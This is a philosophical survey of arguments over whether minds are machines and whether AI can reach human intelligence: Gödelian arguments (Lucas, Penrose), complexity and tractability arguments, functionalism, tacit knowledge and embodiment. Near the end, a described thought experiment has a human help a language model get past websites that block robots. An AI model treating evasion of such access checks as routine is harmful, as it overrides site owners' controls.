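A defender could say that Lucas meant what an ideal mind could do in principle, with unlimited time and no mistakes. But that mind would need to be able to tell whether every system is consistent. No machine can do that, so anyone who assumes that minds can has already assumed that they are not machines.

Lucas knew that his argument depended on consistency, and he discussed Putnam's suggestion that people are inconsistent machines. He objected that anything follows from a contradiction, yet people don't assert just anything. When they notice a contradiction in what they have said, they retract one of the statements. He concluded that people are fallible rather than inconsistent, and that a person may reasonably assert their own consistency, partly because people can resolve not to tolerate contradictions.

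He seems right that people are not indifferent to contradiction. But people can resolve to be consistent without knowing that they are. Gottlob Frege spent years building arithmetic on a few principles that he thought were secure, until Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in them in a 1902 letter. We could also program a machine to withdraw one of two contradictory statements but, as with Frege, this would not guarantee that no other contradictions remained.

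### What Gödel himself concluded

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion in a lecture of 1951. He distinguished mathematical truth from what the human mind could ever prove, again imagining a mind with unlimited time that never makes mistakes. He argued that at least one of two things must hold:

- no machine's output matches everything the human mind could prove, or
- there are mathematical truths that no human being could ever prove.

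Suppose a machine could produce exactly the mathematical statements that the human mind can prove. Those statements would all be true, since nobody can prove a falsehood. By the first incompleteness theorem, there would then be a mathematical truth that the machine could not produce, and so the mind could not prove it either. Therefore either no machine matches the mind in mathematics, or there are mathematical truths the mind cannot prove. Gödel called this conclusion a "mathematically established fact". He believed that the mind is not a machine and can prove every mathematical truth, but he did not think he could prove this.

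He also saw how a mind could be a machine despite his theorems. Some formal system might produce exactly what we can prove, but we could never be mathematically certain that everything it produces is true. The mind would then be a finite machine "unable to completely understand its own functioning".

Logicians have since made this precise. Koellner sets out a system of axioms for truth, for provability in a formal system, and for what an ideal mind can prove. The axioms assume a great deal in Lucas's favor, including that the ideal mind knows every truth of elementary logic, even those with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. William Reinhardt proved in the 1980s that Gödel's either-or conclusion follows from these axioms, but also that no contradiction follows if we add that the ideal mind is a Turing machine. In 2000 Timothy Carlson proved that the mind can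 even know that it is a Turing machine. The axioms only rule out the mind knowing which Turing machine it is. Similarly, you can know before a raffle that one of the tickets will win without knowing which one.

Koellner hoped this would put the early arguments of Lucas and Penrose to rest. These results show only that Lucas's assumptions are compatible with the mind being a machine, not that it is one.

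### Penrose's second attempt

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose argued that mathematicians do not use any procedure that they could know to be sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. This is close to what Gödel had said. Penrose then tried to rule out the possibility that we use a sound procedure but cannot recognise it as sound. He argued that any such procedure would consist of axioms and rules, and that we would surely find each of them evident, since we rely on them all the time.

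Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, replied that the procedure might be a simulation of an entire brain, or a neural network that takes in a statement and eventually answers yes or no. Any such program corresponds to a formal system, but one of that system's "rules" might be as complicated as the whole network, and nobody could tell by looking whether such a rule ever leads from a true statement to a false one.

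Penrose's book also contained a second argument, which most commentators missed because it was buried at the end of a long chapter, partly in a dialogue with a robot. In Chalmers's simplified version, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose I know that the formal system F captures all my reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, so I know that F is sound.
3. If we add the true statement "I am F" to F, we get a larger system, F′, and I know that this is sound too.
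4. So I know that the unprovable sentence of F′ is true.
5. But on the supposition in step 1, my reasoning is now equivalent to F′, in which this sentence has no proof.
6. This is a contradiction, so F does not capture my reasoning after all.

This is cleverer than Lucas's argument, because I infer that F is sound from the supposition that I am F, without having to examine F and work out whether it is consistent. The argument shows at most that I cannot *know* that I am F. That would still be striking, because it would mean that brain scientists could never discover which system we are.

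Chalmers argued that the problem is step 2, the claim that I know my own reasoning to be sound. With help from Daryl McCullough, he showed that this claim leads to a contradiction even without any assumption about machines. By Gödel's method we can build a sentence H that amounts to "I do not believe H". If I believed H, I would notice that I believed it and see that H was false, so I would have contradicted myself. But I am certain that I never contradict myself, so I conclude that I don't believe H. This conclusion is H itself, so I now believe H and have contradicted myself. Any reasoner who can follow these steps and is completely certain of its own consistency will therefore contradict itself, whether or not it is a machine. So the contradiction that Penrose found is no evidence that we are not machines.

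Another problem with the second argument is that it applies the words "true" and "provable" to sentences that themselves contain those words, which can produce paradoxes such as "This sentence is false." Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, restated the argument in DTK, a formal system that allows such sentences but restricts what we may infer from them. In DTK, we can prove Gödel's either-or conclusion, but Penrose's argument is invalid, and we can neither prove nor refute either half of the conclusion. *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* similarly found that no consistent theory lets us state the argument rigorously in a straightforward way.

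Penrose still has some defenders. *Analysis of Penrose’s Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* (Corradini and Galvan, 2022) argues that the two steps Koellner rejected become legitimate if we interpret them as being about arithmetic only. Corradini and Galvan (2024) took this further in *A Note on Gödel’s First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*. They proved that if some formal system matches everything people can know about arithmetic, people can still know at least one other statement that the system does not contain. This statement is not purely mathematical, because it also involves notions such as truth or knowledge. So the mind and the system differ whether or not they match on arithmetic. But Corradini and Galvan point out that this does not make the mind superior, because the system might contain arithmetical results that no human being can reach. In that case, people could not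 know whether the system was consistent. Their proof also relies on the powers that DTK gives to an idealised human knower, which no actual mathematician has.

### Systems too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith made a different mathematical argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022; second edition 2025). They start from complex systems, such as the weather, a turbulent river, a conversation or a brain. We usually cannot solve the equations for such a system exactly, and approximations soon go wrong because small errors grow. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every day, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about ten days.

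Jonathan Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, reconstructs their argument in four steps:

1. No computation can adequately model certain complex systems, where a model is adequate if its predictions are accurate enough to rely on for the purpose at hand.
2. People cope with the world.
3. If our brains are computers, we cope only by adequately modelling some of the complex systems around us.
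4. So our brains are not computers.

Landgrebe and Smith think that people cope with the world without modelling it, because their bodies and brains interact with it directly. Philosophers who hold this kind of view often give the example of the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine's speed steady without calculating anything. Two heavy balls hang on hinged arms from a spindle that the engine turns. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine down.

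Jonathan Simon grants the first step for the sake of argument, but objects that "cope" is ambiguous. It might mean doing as well as someone with adequate models of these systems, but we don't cope in that sense, since people get caught in storms and lose their savings in stock market crashes. If it means only that we get by, a brain could do this by computing rough predictions and correcting them as it goes. A cyclist on a windy day cannot predict the gusts, but can steer back after each one. A computer can do this too. Many modern engines have an electronic governor that measures the speed and calculates how far to move the valve.

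Landgrebe and Smith also argue that the brain is one of these complex systems, so nobody could run a faithful copy of one on a computer, and that brains are therefore not computers. Jonathan Simon gives two replies, depending on what the copy has to match. If it only has to behave like a human brain, a program might do that without matching exactly what any particular brain will do. A good weather program can likewise produce storms that form and move as real storms do, although no program can predict next month's weather. If the copy does have to match one brain exactly, the lack of such a copy does not show that brains aren't computers, because a laptop whose program reacts to faint noise from its microphone is a computer and is unpredictable in the same way.

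William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, asks in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) how Landgrebe and Smith know that nobody can model these systems. He distinguishes between no method being known and no method being possible. Landgrebe and Smith claim that no method is possible, and compare this claim to Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But they give no such proof. They show at length that existing methods fail, and then cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out the revolution in mathematics that would be needed. Rapaport compares this to arguing that nobody can get to the moon because no ladder is long enough.

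He also doubts that anyone needs such accurate models. Landgrebe and Smith wrote that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that only a mathematical proof can provide. Human drivers have never had that kind of reliability, and driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities without it. Rapaport quotes Brian Cantwell Smith's point that every model has to leave things out, because a thinker who ignored nothing would be too overwhelmed to act. People have to manage with partial models, so it is unclear why a machine would need complete ones.

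The argument has also done badly as a prediction about language. In a passage Rapaport quotes, Landgrebe and Smith say it is impossible "to even begin to collect" enough data to train a neural network to respond suitably in any conversation. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months after their book came out. Rapaport thought in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably did respond suitably, though he agreed with them that it did not understand what it said. Landgrebe and Smith have a stronger case about guarantees. Nobody can prove that a system trained on past data will behave well in every new situation, which is a good reason to be careful about where we use one.

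### The claim that learning from people would take too long

In 2024 van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claimed in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* to have proved that creating systems with human-like cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no computer could handle large cases. For example, one way to find a program that fits some data is to try every program in turn. There are about 10³⁰ programs 100 binary digits long, so testing a billion every second would take about 40 trillion years, and a useful program would be far longer.

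The paper describes an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by learning from examples. Each example pairs a situation with something a person did in it. She has to find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that chooses suitable behaviour more often than guessing would. As Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out the definition, the program A has to satisfy

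Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that suit s. If 5 behaviours out of 100 are suitable, guessing succeeds 5 per cent of the time, and the program only has to beat that by a small margin, ε(n), which may shrink as the situations get longer, but not too fast. The search for such a program doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as its chance of success is not negligible. This is a very low standard for human-like behaviour, so a proof that nobody could meet it would be impressive.

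The proof relies on a puzzle that Shuichi Hirahara proved to be NP-hard in 2022. This means that a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that most computer scientists believe have none. The puzzle gives a set of questions with yes-or-no answers and guarantees that either some short, fast program predicts every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to decide which is true. If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could feed it the data from the puzzle and test the resulting program on new questions. If the program did noticeably better than chance, the first alternative would be true, and otherwise the second. Since almost nobody thinks that a fast way to solve the puzzle exists, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that her learning method does not exist either.

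Guerzhoy found a gap in this argument. Dr Ingenia's method was meant to learn from human behaviour, but the data in the puzzle can come from almost any process that a computer can run quickly. A method might therefore learn human behaviour well and still fail on the puzzle. The paper's appendix avoids this problem by requiring a method that works for any data. But then the theorem shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

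Guerzhoy shows that the same proof gives a false result when applied to a different task. If we replace human behaviour with the labels on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, every step still works, and we seem to have proved that labelling the photographs cannot be learned. Neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The proof would apply equally to learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, which is trivial.

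The theorem is about the worst case, and a problem that is hard in the worst case may be easy in the cases that come up. Working out whether a long list of conditions can all be true together is hard in general, but easy if each condition mentions only two things. Human behaviour also has a lot of structure that makes it easier to learn. For example, chess players make legal moves, and speakers mostly use grammatical sentences. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is like the output of a code designed to look random, which has no structure that a learner could use.

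Someone might answer that people can follow any procedure, including one that produces a secret code. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for this. If the data include their written working, the procedure may be much easier to learn. If the data leave out both the working and the key, predicting the coded messages is impossible, but we learn nothing interesting about human intelligence from this.

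A learning method also has an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. The networks that learned to label photographs look for the same small shapes all over a picture, which suits photographs but would be useless for many other kinds of data. Children learn to behave like people from a limited number of examples, presumably because evolution has given them suitable biases. Nobody has proved that engineers can or can't find biases good enough for general AI, and Guerzhoy says he has not proved the opposite of the paper's claim.

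Current language models give suitable replies in ordinary conversation far more often than guessing would. The theorem is about how the work grows as situations become longer and more complicated, so this success does not refute it, but it does suggest that human conversation is not among the worst cases. Van Rooij and colleagues call existing systems "decoys" that only look like human minds. They may be right, but their theorem sets a standard only for behaviour, so it cannot be used to distinguish a decoy from a mind that behaves in the same way.

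People sometimes leave out an important condition when they repeat the result. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site about language and literature, reported a talk in which van Rooij presented it as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models", but suitable biases are such assumptions. When the Dutch trade publication Computable covered the paper, the claim was that there will never be enough computing power to create human-level AI by machine learning.

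### What each argument would rule out if it were sound

Lucas's argument would apply to every digital computer, whatever its speed or program, including one running a neural network. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) looked back on the original paper and said it was meant to show that minds are not Turing machines. The argument would not rule out people building a mind. In 1961 he accepted that a sufficiently complicated artefact might come to have a mind of its own, though he would no longer have called it a machine. Penrose's version has a similar limit. He thought that brains use physical processes that no computer can simulate, perhaps quantum effects in tiny tubes inside cells, and a device that used the same processes might think as well as we do.

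Landgrebe and Smith's argument would go further, because they deny that intelligence is computation of any kind, analogue or digital. They hold that engineers need a mathematical model of human-level intelligence before they can build one, so changing the hardware would not help. But engineers might still produce one without a model, as people built working steam engines before any theory of heat explained them.

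The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues would rule out only learning human-like behaviour from examples in a realistic amount of time. It would not count against the view that thinking is computing, which they describe as a useful conceptual tool for cognitive science. Someone could accept both the theorem and that view by holding that the mind runs a program that nobody could find in this way.

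## The case that understanding is a kind of computation, and what learning machines add to it

None of the mathematical arguments shows that a brain does something no computer could copy. People who think that understanding is computation also have a positive argument, which starts from physics:

1. What people do results from physical processes in their brains and bodies, together with whatever reaches their senses.
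2. A digital computer can approximate those processes closely enough to reproduce their results.
3. So a digital computer with suitable senses and limbs could behave as a person does.

A single nerve cell shows what "closely enough" means. Suppose the voltage across its membrane is 20 millivolts above the resting level, and this excess leaks away at a rate of a tenth of what remains per millisecond. The excess falls smoothly, and calculus gives its exact value after ten milliseconds, 7.36 millivolts. A digital computer has to work in steps. If it removes a tenth of the excess every millisecond, it gets 6.97. Steps of a tenth of a millisecond give 7.32, and steps of a hundredth give 7.35. Real nerve cells are far more complicated, but in 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the nerve impulse, and computers solve those in small steps too.

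The simulation's steps need not be infinitely short, because brains are noisy. A connection between two nerve cells often fails to pass on a signal, yet people still think well. A simulation with errors smaller than this noise would soon diverge from the original brain, but if the same brain could be run twice, the two runs would soon diverge too.

The conclusion is only that such a computer is possible. It does not imply that one will be built by any particular date, or that any current research is getting closer to building one.

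### What the opponents reject

Penrose denies that a computer can approximate everything a brain does. His claim requires a physical process that no program can simulate, and the established laws of physics do not seem to contain one. A digital computer can simulate quantum mechanics, although doing so can take an extremely long time. So his position depends on a discovery that physicists have not made.

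Landgrebe and Smith deny that anyone can model a system as complex as a brain, and the Norwegian philosopher Ragnar Fjelland agrees in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* (2024). He reports Chalmers's argument that the brain is a machine, so people will be able to emulate it (run a working copy on a computer), and Anders Sandberg's view that nothing we know about brains or technology fundamentally prevents this. Fjelland answers that a brain is an organism, not a machine. He repeats Landgrebe and Smith's point that nobody can model even an archaeum, one of the simplest living things, because more than 100,000 biomolecules interact inside it.

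But a model of behaviour may not need to include the molecules. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated a fruit fly's brain from a map of more than 125,000 nerve cells and about 50 million connections. They left out nearly all the chemistry and treated each cell as a unit that adds up signals and fires at a threshold. When they switched on the sugar-tasting cells in the simulation, it predicted which other cells a fly uses to start feeding, and experiments on real flies largely confirmed the predictions. A fly's feeding is far simpler than human thought, but the result shows that we can't work out how much detail a model needs by counting molecules.

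Fjelland had earlier attacked the first premise in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (2020). Francis Crick wrote that our joys, memories and sense of self are no more than the behaviour of nerve cells and their molecules. Fjelland replied that Crick's statement would then also be no more than the behaviour of nerve cells, and asked how it could be true. This does not seem a serious difficulty, because a belief can have physical causes and still be true. When a pocket calculator shows 12 for three times four, currents in a circuit cause the display, and the answer is still right.

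Searle and Gelernter can accept the whole argument from physics and deny only that the resulting computer would understand anything. The argument therefore counts against the claim that computers cannot match human performance, but a computationalist needs a further argument to answer the claim that such a computer would not understand.

### Functionalism and the replaced nerve cells

The case usually rests on functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a creature. The role consists of what normally causes the state, what the state makes the creature do, and how it affects the creature's other mental states. Pain, roughly, is the state that injury causes and that makes a creature wince, want the injury to stop, and be more careful next time. Nerve cells play that role in people, and functionalists see no reason why circuits could not play it in something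 else. If a program can specify the roles that make up understanding, then understanding is a kind of computation.

Functionalists do not have to say that giving good answers is enough for understanding. In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that stores a sensible reply for every conversation that could occur within the length of the test. Nothing inside it plays the role of a belief or a memory, so a functionalist can agree with Block that it has no thoughts.

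The view must also explain purposes, which once seemed to have no place in physics. The psychologist Steven Pinker credits the mathematician Norbert Wiener with explaining them in the 1940s through feedback. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a setting and acts to reduce the difference. Wiener thought living things pursue their goals by more elaborate versions of the same process. Feedback explains how a mechanism can pursue a goal, but not how it could consider whether the goal is worth pursuing.

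In the best-known argument for functionalism, which Chalmers developed in 1995, surgeons replace a person's nerve cells one at a time with chips. Each chip responds to every signal exactly as the old cell did, so the patient goes on describing the sunset in the same words. If chips cannot support experience, either her experience vanishes when she loses one particular cell, or it fades gradually. If it fades, then halfway through she would see a faint pink and sincerely insist that she saw bright red. Chalmers found it hard to believe that a person whose reasoning was intact could be so wrong about her own experience. The same reasoning applies to understanding. It would be strange if she could follow a recipe correctly and explain every step, yet had lost the meaning of half the words without noticing.

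In Searle's version, the patient realises with horror that he is going blind, while he hears his own voice report that he can see a red object. But the cells the surgeons have not yet replaced still receive exactly the same signals as before, so it is hard to see what in his brain could be having the horrified thought.

The chip is the weaker part of the story. Nerve cells also respond to hormones and to chemicals drifting between them, and they grow new connections. A chip that did all this might have to be very like a cell. Experiments could partly settle how much of this matters. A cochlear implant takes over from damaged cells in the inner ear by sending electrical pulses to the hearing nerve, and many deaf people understand speech through one after some practice. The implant crudely copies the cells' signals and almost nothing else about them. Cells deep in the brain may be harder to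 replace.

### Whether the brain is a computer or only resembles one

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta thinks people who reason in this way have forgotten where the comparison with computers came from. In an interview in *Why the brain is not a computer* (Cooperrider, 2026), she recalls starting her career by trying to build computational models of cells in the visual system. Her book *The Brain Abstracted* (2024) is about how scientists simplify things that are too complicated to study whole. They use analogies, describe things mathematically, and break them into parts, and calling the brain a computer combines all three.

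For example, a scientist might describe a cell in the visual system as detecting vertical edges. She shows an animal simple patterns, averages the cell's responses over many trials, and ignores its chemistry, its blood supply and whatever else the animal is doing. The resulting description is useful and may predict a good deal, but she left those things out to make the problem manageable, not because anyone had discovered that they make no difference to the mind. Chirimuuta concludes that the success of such models does not show that the brain is literally a computer, and that expectations of conscious machines or uploaded minds rest on mistaking the model for what it represents. A map also has to leave things out, and a good flat map is no evidence that the countryside is flat. The interview refers to a very short story by Jorge Luis Borges in which an empire's mapmakers draw a map as big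 as the empire, and later generations judge it useless and abandon it.

This is a good objection to the step from "the same computation" to "the same mind". It has less force against the argument from physics, which does not assume that the brain is a computer. Computers can forecast the weather even though the weather is not a computer. Chirimuuta could accept that a detailed enough simulation would behave like a person and still deny that it had a mind. A functionalist has to reply that some simplifications keep what matters. An artificial heart keeps people alive though it leaves out nearly everything about a heart except the pumping, but nobody yet knows what a simplified model of a brain would have to keep in order to have a mind.

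Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, takes the opposite view from Chirimuuta. In *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) he argues that living things literally compute, and did so long before anyone built a computer. He starts with the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out in the 1940s what a machine would need to build a copy of itself: a stored set of instructions, a part that follows them, and a part that copies them for the offspring. Cells turned out to have all three, with DNA as the instructions.

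Agüera y Arcas and his colleagues also published an experiment in 2024 in which they filled a computer's memory with thousands of short strings of random symbols. Some of the symbols happened to be instructions in a very simple programming language. A program repeatedly picked two strings at random, joined them, ran them as code and separated them, so that each could alter the other. Nobody gave the strings a goal. Little happened for a long time, but after millions of these interactions, self-copying strings often appeared and took over the memory. Agüera y Arcas regards intelligence as a later development of the same process. An organism that can predict what will happen to it, and act on the prediction, is more likely to last. On this view, understanding is very good prediction of this kind and requires nothing more.

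The experiment shows that computation alone can produce something with one feature of life, but not that a bacterium *is* a computation. Chirimuuta's question applies here too, because von Neumann's description leaves out most of what a cell is. The answer depends partly on how broadly we define "computation". If it includes any process that copies and follows instructions, then life is computational, but this is close to the weak reading that few people dispute.

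### Learning what nobody can state

The argument from physics is about copying a brain, but neural networks suggest that copying may be unnecessary. In 1950 Turing proposed writing a program for a child's mind, not an adult's, and then educating it. He expected the teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside the pupil.

This bears on an argument against computers that people often draw from Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher who introduced the term "tacit knowledge". Fjelland retells Polanyi's example of the bicycle. A rider who starts to fall to the left turns the handlebars to the left, and stays upright by riding in a series of slight curves. For a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the curve needed is inversely proportional to the square of the bicycle's speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this, and knowing it would not help. Polanyi concluded that "we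 can know more than we can tell". People who use this against computers add that programmers can give a computer only what somebody can tell, so computers will never have tacit knowledge.

That addition was true of symbolic AI, but a small example shows why it is false of a network. The question is again how close to stand to somebody at a party. A program has one unit with three weights: a base distance, an adjustment for a loud room and an adjustment for a friend. Its answer is the base plus whichever adjustments apply. All three weights start at zero. The program learns from measured distances between guests who have never thought about how far apart they stand: 100 centimetres for strangers in a quiet room, 70 for strangers in a loud one, and 80 for friends in a quiet one. After each example, the program subtracts the unit's answer from the measured distance and adds half the result to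 every weight the unit has just used.

| Example | Unit's answer | Measured | New base | New "loud" | New "friend" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, stranger | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Loud, stranger | 50 | 70 | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| Quiet, friend | 60 | 80 | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| Quiet, stranger | 70 | 100 | 85 | 10 | 10 |
| Loud, stranger | 95 | 70 | 72.5 | −2.5 | 10 |
| Quiet, friend | 82.5 | 80 | 71.25 | −2.5 | 8.75 |

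After the first three examples, the unit wrongly adds distance when the room is loud, because it is still raising all its weights from zero. The next three examples begin to correct this. After twenty rounds the weights are 99.1, −29.3 and −19.1, and all three answers are within about a centimetre of the measurements. The unit was given no example of friends in a loud room, but it now predicts a distance of about 51 centimetres for them. Nobody gave the program the rule that noise brings people about 30 centimetres closer, and the guests could not have stated it.

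With three weights, we can read off the rule after training. This would be harder with a larger network, but a single unit is very limited. If friends in a loud room stood 90 centimetres apart, no choice of three weights would fit all four cases, because noise would have to bring strangers closer together and push friends further apart. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with one layer of adjustable weights have many such limits. Adding layers between the input and the output removes this one. Back-propagation trains these layers by working backwards from the error in the output to find how a small change in each weight would alter that error. Papert later conceded, in Daedalus' *Artificial Intelligence* (1988), that he and Minsky had shown much less against networks than their readers supposed.

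The alternative was to write the knowledge down, as Douglas Lenat set out to do for common sense in the 1980s with a project called Cyc. Staff entered facts such as that people have to be awake to eat. After forty years Cyc held 25 million entries, according to *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, an announcement by the publisher Taylor & Francis. That is twenty-five times the million that Minsky had allowed for doubters, and Cyc still could not handle ordinary situations in general. Language models answer everyday questions much better, without anybody having given them a list of facts. The vast amounts of text they learned from did include many of Lenat's facts, but nobody had to state when each fact matters.

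Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, suggested a new title for Dreyfus's book *What Computers Can't Do*. Fjelland reports that they thought the title should refer to what logical, rule-based systems "without learning" can't do.

### Whether a network goes on as people do

The Dreyfus brothers partly agreed. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), they welcomed the revival of neural networks. They thought it vindicated Frank Rosenblatt, who had built learning networks in the 1950s because he expected the everyday world to be too hard to formalise. A child who plays with water and sand for years may learn how to respond to typical cases without an underlying theory of physics. In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992), the brothers described expert skill as responding through neuron connections that the results of past responses have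 changed, which is close to a description of training. The philosopher Michael Sharkey complains that Hubert Dreyfus became too receptive to such networks and ended up reducing intelligence to electrical events.

The brothers nevertheless thought that networks might fail, and the party example shows why. The unit puts friends in a loud room 51 centimetres apart because it can only add its adjustments together. A unit that applied only the larger adjustment would fit the three examples just as well but put those friends 70 centimetres apart, and the examples don't settle which is right. When a network gives a strange answer, its designer says that it has failed to generalise to new cases of the same type. The brothers replied that we could equally say it had been using a different idea of "the same type" all along, like Wittgenstein's pupil who writes 1004 after 1000. Every "continue this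 sequence" question in an intelligence test has more than one possible answer, and people agree on one because they share a sense of what is reasonable.

A designer can build the network so that it can generalise only in approved ways. But the brothers argued that the intelligence would then be the designer's, and would not carry over to situations the designer had not considered. They suggested that a network might need the size, architecture and initial connections of a human brain to share our sense of what is reasonable. To learn from its own experience as we do, it might also have to share our needs, desires and emotions, and have a body that can get hurt.

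This criticism applies better to the small networks of 1988, whose designers chose the permitted answers for one task at a time. Engineers now use much the same architecture for translation, programming and medical questions, so they cannot have built in the right way to generalise for each. But the underlying problem remains. In 2016, researchers at the University of Washington built a program that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They chose the pictures to produce this fault, so that they could test a way of exposing such faults, though Fjelland presents it as an accident. Still, "wolf" and "snow" fitted the training pictures equally well. Google's flu tracker, which estimated the spread of flu from people's searches, did go wrong by accident. In 2013 it reported twice as many doctor visits as the official count. Some of its search terms probably went with winter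 and not with flu.

Language models make errors of a related kind. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* discusses a school problem in which a boy called Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of them are a bit smaller than average. Size doesn't affect the count, so he has 190, but some models subtracted the five. Researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse on variations like this than on the original problems. Newer models usually get this one right, but even Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in late 2025 that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The brothers' worry has therefore become a question of degree, since networks generalise well enough to be useful across a very wide range but still go wrong where a person would not.

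### Computers that are not in the world

Fjelland accepted in 2020 that networks can acquire tacit knowledge, and gave AlphaGo as his example, since expert Go players often cannot explain a good move. But he thought it had done so only in the tidy world of a game. His main argument was that a computer must know what causes what to have human-like intelligence, and that data about which things occur together are not enough. His age and the price of petrol, for example, have risen together, but neither causes the other. To find causes, we have to change something and see what follows, as a physicist does in the laboratory. Fjelland concluded that computers cannot do this because they are not in the world, as he put it, meaning that they have no bodies, do not grow up in a culture and do not act.

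But people learn many causes without changing anything themselves. One of Fjelland's own examples is smoking and lung cancer. Researchers could not make one group of people smoke for thirty years, so they compared people who already smoked with people who did not. Everyone else learned the result by reading about it. A program can also act. A language model can change one line of software, run the tests and find that a fault has gone. Like the physicist, it makes a change and observes the result.

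Fjelland tested his view on Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won several prizes. He asked whose hand he would be holding if he shook Mitsuku's hand. Mitsuku called this a dumb question and, when he asked why, eventually replied, "Why do I exist?" He commented that any child could have explained why the question was dumb. Any current language model can also explain this, though it learned from a great deal of text written by people with bodies and had no childhood.

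The American computer scientist Peter Denning (2027), in *Turing's Mistake*, a book whose publisher was already promoting it in 2026, bases a similar conclusion on tacit knowledge. He blames Turing for the idea that intelligence can exist without a body. This is a little hard on Turing, who also suggested giving a machine the best sense organs that money could buy and then teaching it English. According to *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, Denning lists five kinds of tacit knowledge that machine learning cannot capture:

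- common sense
- our everyday dealings with other people and our surroundings
- feelings and perceptions
- skills of performance, such as playing the violin
- social and historical culture

He argues that the "representation problem" puts them out of reach. A computer can work only on what is encoded in some physical form, and we cannot encode tacit knowledge because we do not know how our bodies hold it. A virtuoso, for example, cannot tell a pupil how to play beautifully.

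This argument confuses stating knowledge with storing it. The three weights in the party example store something the guests could not state, and the programmer did not have to know how the guests' bodies held it. Denning comes close to admitting this when he says that neural networks will develop tacit knowledge of their own, which people will be unable to read. If so, a digital computer can hold tacit knowledge, and his conclusion has to rest on the human kind being special. It may be special in the case of feelings. He says that a robot could not grasp how a musician feels when playing, and a robot that copied every movement would not prove him wrong. His case is weaker for common sense, because his evidence is Cyc, which never learned from examples in the way that networks do.

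### Whether intelligence needs a body

A direct reply to Fjelland and Denning comes from Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. They agree with the critics that shuffling symbols is not enough and that symbols have to be grounded in something outside them. But they deny that this something has to be the physical world. They define intelligence as having four abilities, and argue that a program with no body could have each of them:

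- It could have motivation if its environment made some states better than others for its goal.
- It could predict. Language models already do, and Ma and Narayanan think that this one does not even need grounding.
- It could understand causes by acting in a digital environment with consistent rules and seeing what changed.
- It could learn from experience, as programs have done by playing millions of games of chess and Go against themselves.

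Their example is a language model that must earn a set amount of money online by a deadline. It can write and run programs, keep notes, sell software, and compare how much each of its methods earns. A human helper transfers money and gets the model past websites that block robots, but all the ideas must come from the model.

The argument is good against anyone who says intelligence of every kind needs a body. It is weaker against Dreyfus, because Ma and Narayanan set aside much of what he was talking about. They count emotion, consciousness and choosing one's own goals as features of human intelligence only, and they say an intelligent agent does not need a feel for the physical world. The argument will not persuade someone whose definition of intelligence includes catching a ball. Ma and Narayanan also concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in systems with bodies,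 because a digital world as rich as the real one is hard to build.

Engineers can also give a network a body. In 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence reported that a network called π0.5 had controlled wheeled, two-armed robots as they cleared up kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Later that year the company said that letting a successor improve through practice and corrections had more than doubled the robots' output on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved their failures, and that one robot had made espresso for thirteen hours. These are the company's own figures, and a robot that often fails to fold a shirt is far behind most ten-year-olds. But the robots learned some of this skill from demonstration and practice, without anyone writing down how to fold a shirt, so Denning's claim that we cannot communicate skills of performance to machines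 looks too strong.

In *The Metaphysics We Train*, Heman Shakeri (2026), a data scientist who draws on Heidegger, grants all these successes and accepts that networks escape Dreyfus's objection to rules. In a language model, the attention mechanism calculates how much each earlier word should count at each step, so no one has to write a rule about which words are relevant. But he thinks the field has exchanged one mistake for another, which he calls "optimization as ontology", meaning that it treats everything in the world as a quantity to make larger or smaller.

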